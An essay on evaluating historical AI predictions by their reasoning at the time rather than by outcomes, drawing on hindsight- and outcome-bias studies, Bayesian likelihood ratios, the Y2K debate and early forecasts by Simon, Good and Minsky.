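# Judging past AI predictions by their reasoning at the time rather than by their outcomes

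## What it means to judge a prediction by its reasoning

People have made forecasts about artificial intelligence since the field began. The researchers who in 1955 proposed its founding workshop at Dartmouth College expected quick progress. Over the following decades, others predicted dates for human-level AI, meaning a machine that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Many of those dates passed without such a machine. AI risk forecasters now also publish scenarios of serious harm from advanced AI and estimates of the risk, some high and some low.

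Critics argue that because AI researchers have been wrong about their own field since the 1950s, nobody should put much belief in what they forecast now. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) wrote in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that the industry's insiders have usually predicted wrongly, and that a job in AI makes their commentary less trustworthy rather than more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares the fear of AI to a century of other fears. His examples include a British prime minister who expected the next war to wipe out European civilization and Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 saw the world heading unstoppably for nuclear war.

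The same kind of argument can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues that readers should now listen to a few specialists whose warnings about AI sounded crazy, because they have kept turning out to be right over the past decade. Both Ball and Bregman go straight from a track record to a degree of belief. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, also calls the record of predicting disruptive events "abysmal", but she first tells readers to ask what data and evidence support a number. That question is separate from whether earlier numbers came true, and it is a better place to start.

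### Two ways to judge a forecast

Outcome evaluation means judging a forecast by whether it came true, and process evaluation means judging it by the evidence and reasoning behind it at the time. The two usually agree, so people rarely separate them.

Suppose Anna has a plane to catch. She checks the traffic, sees that the drive takes forty minutes, allows seventy, and predicts that she will make her flight. On most days she does, and both her reasoning and her result are good. One morning an overturned lorry shuts the motorway for three hours and she misses the plane, though she reasoned just as well as on any other day. Her brother Ben leaves thirty minutes before the gate closes and predicts that he will make his flight because he has never missed one. If the plane is two hours late, he catches it, and his prediction comes true despite his bad reasoning. If the plane is on time, he misses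 it, and both his reasoning and his result are bad. Someone who looked only at who boarded would rate Ben's prediction on the day of the late plane above Anna's on the day of the lorry, even though she reasoned better.

A forecast was reasonable if the evidence available at the time supported it at the confidence the forecaster stated. Philosophers and lawyers call this an "ex ante" judgement. If Anna had said that nothing could make her late, she would have been overconfident even on the mornings when she boards. Process evaluation therefore doesn't excuse every failed forecast, and it can count against forecasters who turned out to be right.

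John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with what the roboticist Hans Moravec later called the "then-plausible goal" of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade (Open Philanthropy, 2016). No such machine existed in 1973, but that outcome can't settle whether the goal was plausible in 1963, which depends on what people knew then.

This idea is not new. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld's complaint, from 1662, that people "fail to discriminate between fortune and wisdom". It also quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet", and its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. A forecast is simpler than a decision in that it contains only the odds. Whether anyone should have spent money or passed laws because of a forecast is a separate question, and a person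 can get the forecast right and the decision wrong, or the reverse.

### Hindsight bias

Process evaluation is difficult because the judge usually knows how things turned out, and people who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was. This tendency is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic measurements of it in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

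Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814, but not how it ended. A "Before" group estimated the probability of four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four "After" groups read the same passage plus a sentence that gave one of the endings as what really happened. Each group got a different ending, so three of the four got a false one. The After groups then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the passage.

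Among the English-speaking students, the Before group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% in the Before group. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, and in all 24 comparisons students rated an ending as more likely when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

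The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, and the ending they believed affected their ratings. Those who believed the British had won gave a lot of weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it much less. Modern readers of AI papers from the 1960s are in the same position, because they know which lines of research stalled. Every early hint of trouble stands out to them, and they can easily forget how many other hints pointed elsewhere.

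Telling people to ignore the ending did not remove the gap. When Fischhoff told another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, it shrank only to 9.2 points. When he asked a further 94 to guess how other students who did not know the ending had answered, it was still 8.7 points. Grading a forecaster from 1965 is very nearly the same as that last task. People also misremember their own predictions. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. A forecaster's written record is therefore better evidence of what they thought than their later memory of it.

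The size of the effect is unsettled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect with 890 participants and found d = 0.60, where d is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only d = 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Pinto's 2024 attempt also failed, but its summary is so similar to that of Seda and colleagues that the two may report the same data. A meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski (1991) found a small overall effect of r = .17.

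So the bias is probably real and often modest. Even a modest bias is a problem for a reader who works through twenty failed predictions from the 1960s, because the errors all lean in the same direction and don't cancel out. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. For old AI forecasts, that means going back to dated documents and rebuilding what people knew, tried and disputed at the time.

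### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias distorts a judge's estimate of the odds. Outcome bias is the tendency to let the result change one's rating of a decision even when one knows the odds and everything else the decider knew.

Baron and Hershey tested whether outcomes affect how people judge decisions by asking 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student rated this case twice, at separate points in the questionnaire, once with a successful operation and once with the patient dying. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and the instructions reminded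 students to rate the thinking behind the decision.

Students rated the physician's choice 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher when they turned out well. An outcome can be fair evidence when it reveals something about what the decider knew, but Baron and Hershey had tried to rule this out by giving the students all the relevant information. Most students seem to have agreed that outcomes should not count. Of the eight whom the experimenters asked afterwards, seven said so and one was unsure, yet those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

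In a later experiment in the same paper, Baron and Hershey asked 111 members of a class whether they would let another student gamble on their behalf, with a red card winning $20. In one version, the other student first drew from a "mystery" deck, whose mix of red and black cards was unknown, and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. The student who won had drawn a red card first, which was evidence that the mystery deck was rich in red, so switching was a mistake. The student who lost had drawn a black card first, so switching was right. Yet people tended to trust the winner more and the loser less. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the student decide for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

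The first experiment had only twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 participants recruited online. They used only the heart operation and showed each person only one ending, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. The effect was large, with d = 1.10 when the physician made the decision and d = 0.77 when the patient did. The new design and the use of a single case may account for part of its size.

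In the replication, only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and they still showed the bias (d = 0.64). Most of the others thought it right to take the outcome into account, so for them the effect looks more like a policy than a mistake. That policy is sensible when the judge has little other information, but these participants knew about the 8% and did not need the outcome.

### An outcome that keeps changing

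Old forecasts about AI are especially hard to judge by outcome because, for many of them, the outcome depends on when one looks. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs over the proof's 17 million lines of code and confirmed every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of today's language models, thinks current systems fall far short of animals and humans in planning and in understanding the physical world. Yet even he has "no question" that machines will one day match human intelligence in all domains (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning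 Abstractions*).

In 1990, the AI predictions of the 1960s were easy to dismiss as fantasy. In 2026, some of them seem mistaken more about timing than about what AI would eventually do. A forecaster who said ten years was still wrong, because the date was part of the prediction. But opinions of these predictions have changed greatly since 1990, even though the evidence researchers had in the 1960s is the same. That is a good reason to study the evidence itself rather than rely on current opinion.

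### Calibration and the outside view

Outcomes are much more informative when many predictions are judged together. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Someone who honestly puts 10% on a catastrophe therefore expects to look like an alarmist nine times out of ten. Mueller and Véliz both criticize a forecast of roughly that size, which a decade without a catastrophe would not refute.

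Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* applies the idea to AI milestones for which experts had given the year by which they saw a 50% chance of success. If such dates are well calibrated, about half the milestones should arrive early and half late. The experts' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. That is encouraging, but twelve is a small sample. Even if each milestone independently had a 70% chance of running late, six or fewer of the twelve would be late about 12% of the time. AI milestones also tend to move together, so twelve of them provide less information than twelve independent events would. A single forecast of a single event, such as the date of human-level AI, can't be checked this way because there is no batch of outcomes to count.

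One way around this is to take the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out, without going into the details of the case at hand. The argument from past failure is an outside view, and it deserves some respect because insiders absorbed in the details of their own case can easily miss a pattern that a stranger would spot. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) says that the reasoning behind each prediction of doom needs a separate evaluation, while the number of such predictions suggests a common pattern in how they spread.

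Ball, Mueller and Bregman get different answers because they count different predictions as "similar". Ball counts the predictions of people who work in AI, Mueller counts predictions of war and ruin, and Bregman counts ten years of warnings about AI in particular. A list of failures also doesn't give a failure rate, because some warnings came true, including those about tobacco and leaded petrol. Nobody can say how much a failed warning should count without knowing roughly how many came true.

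Even a proper rate would carry over to the present only if today's forecasters are likely to fail for the same reasons. Every forecast rests on a bridging assumption, the often unstated step from the forecaster's evidence to the conclusion. If the optimists of the 1960s went wrong at a step that current forecasters still take, their failure should count heavily against current forecasts, but it should count for much less if current forecasters reach their conclusions some other way. The only way to find out whether they take the same step is to read what the optimists argued.

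## How much an outcome says about the reasoning behind a forecast

Anyone can check in a minute whether a forecast came true, but reading the argument behind it takes much longer. That reading would be unnecessary if outcomes were a good enough guide to the reasoning. Outcomes are a better guide than the experiments on outcome bias might suggest, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how good they are.

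### When an outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey sort the information about a decision into three kinds. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time. Judge information is what only the person evaluating the decision knows, and it normally includes the outcome. Joint information is what both of them know. In the medical experiment there was no actor information, because the students knew everything the decision maker knew, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about how good the decision was.

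Real judges are rarely so well informed. A stranger at the airport gate who sees Anna board and Ben arrive too late doesn't know when either left home, but might guess that Ben had left himself less time. That guess would usually be right. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of inference. They think someone who knows only that a space shuttle crashed can reasonably start by supposing that somebody made a bad decision. They also think outcomes deserve more weight when decision makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew. A company that announces a date for its own product while raising money has such a motive, so an outsider who can't see its internal test results can fairly hold a missed date against it.

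Courts face the same problem. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, an American case in which a police officer shot a driver dead during a stop. The officer said that the driver had made a quick movement into his coat, as if to reach for a weapon, but the driver turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeal judges held that the jury should not hear that he was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenters replied that it could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. The dissenters seem to have the better argument. The lack of a weapon can't change what the officer saw, but the jury had to work out what he saw, partly from his own account.

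The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that an outcome is informative even for a judge who has all of the forecaster's evidence, because it can be hard to tell what a body of evidence supports. In one of his examples, an analyst has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. The analyst thinks each version is equally likely to be right, then learns that an exposed person did get the cancer. Though the data haven't changed, the analyst should now be almost certain that the first version is right.

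A reader of old AI forecasts can be in a similar position, with access to every relevant paper from 1965 but still unsure how strongly a program's success on small problems supported a forecast about large ones. If forecasts that relied on this inference kept failing, the failures are a reason to think the inference was weak all along. "Track record matters," Hedden writes, and it matters most for reasoning that many forecasters shared.

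His argument shows which way a judge should move, but not how far. Hedden says that people may move too far, or for bad reasons such as a wish for closure. The outcome in his cancer example is also unusually informative. Suppose instead that a reader is evenly split on whether some old evidence made success 60% likely or 30% likely. Learning that the forecast failed should lower the reader's confidence in the more favourable view from 50% to about 36%, a real change but well short of a refutation.

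### The exchange between Hershey and Baron and Lipshitz

Psychologists have argued about when judging by outcomes is a mistake. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave Israel Defense Forces officers four versions of a military case. The decision maker either obeyed orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation called for, and each choice either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified and thought that better decision making had produced them.

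Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, argued that research of this kind failed to establish a bias. Their objection fits the distinction they drew in 1988. If a judge doesn't know everything the decision maker knew, rating a decision higher because it succeeded may be a sensible inference about the missing information.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, gave two replies. The first was that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether they are biased. That seems right, but it leaves open whether people should judge this way. The second was that the criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". An example of the ordinary fallacy is "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore it rained." The probabilistic version would be "Bad reasoning often leads to failure; this forecast failed; therefore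 the reasoning was probably bad."

A failed forecast doesn't by itself show that the reasoning was probably bad, because that also depends on how often good reasoning fails and how common bad reasoning is. Suppose forecasters make 100 forecasts, each with 90% confidence. Calibrated forecasters make 90 of them, and one in ten of their 90% forecasts fails. Unreliable forecasters make the other ten, and half of their forecasts fail, whatever confidence they state. On average, nine of the calibrated forecasters' forecasts and five of the unreliable forecasters' forecasts will fail, so most failures come from calibrated forecasters even though an unreliable forecaster's forecast is five times as likely to fail.

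Still, a failure is evidence, because it raises the chance that the forecaster was unreliable from 10% to 5 in 14, or about 36%. An outcome can be fair evidence of poor reasoning even when poor reasoning remains less likely than not.

### The likelihood ratio

The calculation works for any forecast. Write U for "the forecaster is unreliable", C for "the forecaster is calibrated" and M for "the forecast missed". Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives one equation for each hypothesis:

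P(U | M) = P(M | U) × P(U) / P(M)

P(C | M) = P(M | C) × P(C) / P(M)

Dividing the first by the second removes P(M):

P(U | M) / P(C | M) = [P(M | U) / P(M | C)] × [P(U) / P(C)]

The last bracket holds the odds before anyone knew the outcome. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the miss was if the forecaster is unreliable than if they are calibrated. Wittlin illustrates the rule with a murder trial. A juror puts the chance of guilt at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and then hears testimony that is six times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 3, a probability of two thirds.

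For a missed 90% claim, the ratio is 0.5/0.1, so the miss counts 5 to 1 against the forecaster. A missed 60% claim gives 0.5/0.4, which is only 1.25 to 1. In the group of 100 above, it would raise the chance that the forecaster is unreliable from 10% to just 12%. The same method gives the credit a forecaster earns when a claim comes true:

| Stated confidence | If the claim fails, odds against the forecaster | If it comes true, odds in the forecaster's favour |
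|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.25 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 70% | 1.67 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 99% | 50 to 1 | 1.98 to 1 |

A single success can never count for more than 2 to 1 in this comparison, since even the unreliable forecaster is right half the time. A single failure can count for far more, depending almost entirely on the stated confidence, so lists of failed AI predictions are hard to interpret when they leave the confidence out. Someone who wrote that a machine "will" do something by 1980 may have meant 99% or 70%. The miss counts 50 to 1 if they meant 99%, but less than 2 to 1 if they meant 70%.

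These figures also depend on which forecaster is used for comparison. Compared with one whose 90% claims come true 70% of the time, a missed 90% claim counts 3 to 1 against good calibration, not 5 to 1. Calibration is also only a proxy for reasoning, because a person can be well calibrated by copying sensible colleagues, and a careful thinker can be badly calibrated in a field that gives little feedback.

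### Misses with a common cause

When forecasts are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Four missed 90% claims give a combined ratio of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625 to 1, against the forecaster. In the group of 100, that would raise the chance of unreliability from 10% to almost 99%.

Suppose that in 1965 somebody gave a 90% chance to each of four achievements by 1975: fluent translation, championship chess, reliable vision and ordinary conversation. Suppose also that all four forecasts relied on the assumption that methods which worked on small problems would work on large ones, so that all four would come true if it held and fail if it didn't. A calibrated forecaster would then have a 10% chance of missing all four. An unreliable forecaster, whose 90% claims come true only half the time, would have a 50% chance if those claims were linked in the same way. Missing all four is therefore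 5 to 1 evidence that the forecaster is unreliable, the same as missing one, because the four forecasts were in effect a single bet.

Most real cases lie somewhere between 5 and 625. To find out where, a judge has to read the arguments and see what the forecasts had in common, because the outcomes alone don't show this. The four misses would be excellent evidence that the assumption was false, but much weaker evidence that it was unreasonable in 1965.

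Successes with a common cause should be discounted in the same way. Four independent 90% claims that come true count about 10 to 1 in the forecaster's favour, but only 1.8 to 1 if they all followed from a single assumption. Bregman's specialists, whose warnings about AI kept turning out to be right, may deserve a good deal of credit, but how much depends partly on whether those warnings rested on separate assumptions or the same one.

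Even weakly correlated forecasts can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If every pair of n forecasts has the same correlation r, their average result is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. For example, 20 forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 are about as informative as three independent ones.

### How long a track record has to be

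If single outcomes are weak evidence, the obvious remedy is to collect more of them. Suppose a judge wants to tell a forecaster whose 90% claims really do come true 90% of the time from one whose 90% claims come true 70% of the time. The judge is willing to condemn the good forecaster wrongly 5% of the time and wants to catch the poor one 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of independent forecasts is:

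n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.9 − 0.7)]² ≈ 19.3

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to wrongly condemning 5% of good forecasters and catching 80% of poor ones. So the judge needs about 20 forecasts. An exact calculation shows that slightly more are needed. With 20 forecasts, the judge should condemn anyone with five or more misses, which wrongly condemns 4.3% of good forecasters and catches 76% of poor ones. Catching more than 80% takes 25 forecasts and a threshold of six misses.

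A gap of 20 percentage points is also a generous assumption. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one whose estimates are noisy. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference between the two, a significance test would detect it less than half the time. Identifying the best of many forecasters is harder still. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with many entrants of varying accuracy and found that the winner was less likely to be among the most accurate than one would expect. With enough entrants, some mediocre forecaster is likely to have a very lucky run. Journalists can make the same kind of lucky forecaster look skilled when they search thousands of old predictions about AI for the person who got it right.

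Researchers who run forecasting tournaments deal with this by asking many questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines skill as consistently strong performance relative to other forecasters, and measures it across many questions to reduce the role of luck. Football suits this approach very well because a tournament produces dozens of clear results within a few weeks. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes the tournaments that the mathematics department at York runs for the World Cup and the European championship, in which participants give probabilities of a win, draw or loss for each match.

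AI forecasts rarely produce enough results to judge a forecaster's reasoning by. Few people have published 20 dated predictions about AI with probabilities. A researcher who makes a 20-year forecast at 35 learns the result at 55, which leaves time for perhaps one more. The researcher could make 20 such forecasts at once, but many of them would probably rely on the same beliefs about computing power or the same favoured method, so they would amount to only a few independent tests.

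Other information about a forecaster is more valuable when their track record is short. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* compared past performance with psychometric traits as predictors of accuracy in forecasting competitions. While records were short, psychometric traits helped to predict who would be accurate later, and intelligence did so consistently. As results built up, past performance became the better predictor. The study did not test the quality of forecasters' written arguments, so it supports process evaluation only indirectly. But most AI forecasters still have short records, and their arguments are often the best other information available.

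### Catastrophes that nobody could score

Forecasts of catastrophe usually come with low probabilities, so the absence of a catastrophe is especially weak evidence against them. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance in the next decade and another gives it 1%. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1 in favour of the second forecaster. Even after ten decades without a catastrophe, each with fresh forecasts of 10% and 1%, the combined ratio would be only 2.6 to 1.

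A catastrophe would count 10 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster, but nobody could use that evidence if the catastrophe killed everyone. Any forecast of human extinction that people are able to score will have failed, whatever the true odds were. Outcomes can therefore damage the reputation of a forecaster who gives such warnings, but can never improve it. People could still score forecasts of smaller disasters, though they would learn whom to trust only after the harm was done.

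### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. If engineers say that a dam will burst and the owners repair it, the dam's survival doesn't count against the engineers. But anyone whose warning didn't come true can tell a similar story, including people who warned about a dam that was already sound.

The year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is a good test because there are two explanations for why it did so little damage, and both have serious defenders. Programmers in the 1960s had saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so many later programs could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the 1990s, experts and officials warned of widespread failures. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing at around $300 billion, and other estimates run to $500 billion. Very little went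 wrong on 1 January 2000. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, recalls that "everyone claimed victory", both the people who had called the problem exaggerated and the people who had spent the money fixing it.

The software engineer Martyn Thomas, who led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, defends the repairs. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists faults that people found before the deadline. In 1997, Chrysler tested one of its assembly plants by setting the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the time clocks needed to pay workers stopped working. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which about 4%, or roughly three, had faults. Even one controller failure would have forced Kraft to stop a production line, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked.

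The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K remediation was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he observes that the absence of serious problems "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program", so he looks at places that had done little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. The United States and Australia warned travellers about some unprepared countries and planned to withdraw embassy staff. Yet Italy had no serious failures, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had not prepared.

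Australia and Italy are the right countries to compare because Australia had spent heavily on repairs and Italy had spent much less. A quiet New Year in Australia was likely whether the repairs had averted a disaster or there had been no disaster to avert, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. A quiet New Year in Italy was likely if the danger was small, but much less likely if the danger was large and only thorough repairs could remove it. If the chances were, say, 95% and 20%, Italy's experience favours the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of nearly 5 to 1.

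Defenders of the repairs can try to raise that 20%. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) concludes that the American effort was justified but calls the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It offers four explanations. Outsiders had known little about how much other countries depended on computers or how ready they were. Those countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realized, using what others had already learned. Multinational companies had fixed their own sites and pushed their hosts to prepare. And backup plans, such as switching to manual operation, had worked better than expected.

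In reply to some of these explanations, Quiggin calls it absurd to suggest that Italy had too few computers to be at risk, and says that countries with older machines should have suffered more. He also asks why Australia didn't borrow the work of others if late starters could safely do so. If a few weeks of hurried work and some staff on standby were enough to keep a country running, the danger was smaller than the warnings had implied. But the countries that had little trouble are not independent cases. Many of them set their computers' clocks back, so one easy fix may explain several of the successes.

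Both sides seem to be right about different forecasts. Chrysler and others ran tests and found faults that would have caused real trouble if left unrepaired. The forecast of general collapse was badly wrong, and people had good evidence against it before January 2000. Many organizations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 without serious failures. Much of the fear had concerned chips embedded in equipment such as lifts and power stations. Their projected failure rate in early 1999 was 2–3%, but by the last quarter of that year, according to the Senate committee, testing pointed to 0.001%. So a warning that was reasonable in 1998 could be unreasonable by the autumn of 1999, even though the outcome in January 2000 was the same in either case.

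When people heed a warning and the harm doesn't come, that alone doesn't show the warning was right. The forecaster should have said beforehand that the harm would come unless people acted, and people should have done enough to make a difference. There should also be some evidence of the danger apart from the warning itself, such as a fault found in a test or worse results where nobody took precautions. A warning without this support should count as an ordinary miss, weighted by the odds its stated confidence implies.

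A blog post also titled *Y2K* presents the Y2K repairs as a model of successful practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The defence that a forecast failed because people acted on it doesn't help the optimists of the 1960s, since their belief that human-level AI was coming did not prevent it. It could help people who warn of harm from AI today. If developers test a model, find the dangerous behaviour that someone predicted and remove it before release, the forecaster is like the engineers who warned Chrysler. If other developers skip the precautions and no harm follows, the case looks more like Italy's.

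## Establishing what was actually predicted

Scoring a forecast requires a claim that can fail, a date and a stated confidence, and many famous predictions about AI have lost at least one of these in retelling. American Heritage (2001) reported that around 1967 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, had promised machines capable of any human work by 1985. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced early forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy and found that Simon wrote this in 1960 and allowed twenty years, which put the deadline at 1980. The 1985 date may come from a 1965 book in which Simon reprinted the text.

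The slip hardly matters to someone judging by outcome, since no such machine existed in 1985 either, but it matters a good deal to someone judging the reasoning. By 1967, but not in 1960, Simon could have read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's long critique of the field's methods and an official American report that found no immediate prospect of machine translation for scientific texts. So the first step in judging a prediction is to go back to the original text and write down what the forecaster claimed, by when, on what conditions and with how much confidence.

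### Four types of prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction. They sort predictions into four types, and each type fails in its own way:

| Type | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | A machine will pass the Turing test by 2000 | The year 2000 ends and no machine has passed |
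| Scenarios | If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow | Such a machine exists and most people keep their jobs |
| Plans | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce an AI | Someone carries out the plan and gets no AI |
| Issues and metastatements | Nobody can build an AI without a new theory of knowledge | Someone builds one without it |

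Only a timeline forecast can fail just because a date has passed, which is probably why lists of failed AI predictions are mostly timelines. If nobody has built the cheap, copyable machine in the second row, the unemployment forecast hasn't been tested, and we can judge only its reasoning.

### Extracting a claim

Many texts don't state a checkable claim, so the reader has to extract one. Armstrong and colleagues' rule is to look for "the most reasonable falsifiable version of the argument", without exaggerating claims one dislikes or narrowing claims one favours. They point out that the first tricks in Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments are to exaggerate an opponent's claims and narrow one's own.

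One of their examples is a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. A machine could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so the result doesn't rule out advanced AI, though it seems to at first. We can infer almost nothing about the future from it.

Armstrong and colleagues are less convincing on the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system can't recognize the truth of certain statements about itself, while a human can. From this they extract the milder prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs. They accept that an author may disown a claim extracted this way. The milder prediction is worth testing, but it isn't what Lucas predicted, and evidence that advanced AIs have trouble with self-reference would hardly vindicate his claim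 that AI is impossible.

The conditions attached to a prediction are also easy to lose. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. Someone compiling a list of predictions would probably record his as 1979. But Good's guess applied only if somebody built such a machine within a hundred years, which he called only "odds on". If that meant a 60% chance, and twenty years was his median estimate, then he gave the machine a 30% chance of existing by 1979 and thought it more likely, at 70%, that it would come later or never.

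### Simon's twenty years

Simon's line that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do" is one of the most quoted early AI forecasts. He began that sentence with "Technologically". In the next, which begins with "Economically", he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it unclear whether Simon was talking about human-level AI at all.

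That seems too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage even if machines do everything better. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) quotes an example from another essay that Simon published in 1960. Suppose computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with equally good results. An hour of computer time then saves a hundred hours of executive work on investments, or ten on grievances. As long as computer time is scarce, a sensible firm uses the computers for investments and leaves grievances to people, even though the computers are faster at both.

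In the same essay, Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". He thought it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem solving within a decade, though he considered machines to match eyes, hands and legs much further off. The famous sentence therefore represents him fairly. He forecast something very like human-level AI, and the forecast failed.

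The sentence leaves out a second forecast, about jobs. Simon expected that people would still be working in 1985, with fewer in routine tasks and more in maintenance, design, management and personal service. Langlois thinks the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". A fair record of Simon's forecasts in 1960 should therefore include at least his fairly accurate forecast about jobs as well as his badly wrong one about what machines would be able to do. He gave no probability for either. The word "surprising" suggests something like 80% or 90% for the ten-year claim, but that is a guess.

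### Minsky in *Life* magazine

Simon's words are certain even though their meaning is disputed, but it is doubtful that Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said the words attributed to him. The journalist Brad Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature for *Life*, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of reaching that level it would be a genius.

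Two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted report that Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a rebuttal. According to one of them, he did so as soon as he saw it in print. That timing makes the denial much more credible, because in 1970 nobody could yet know that the forecast would fail, whereas a denial in 1979, after the deadline, could easily have been attributed to embarrassment. Muehlhauser could not find the rebuttal, so its exact contents are unknown.

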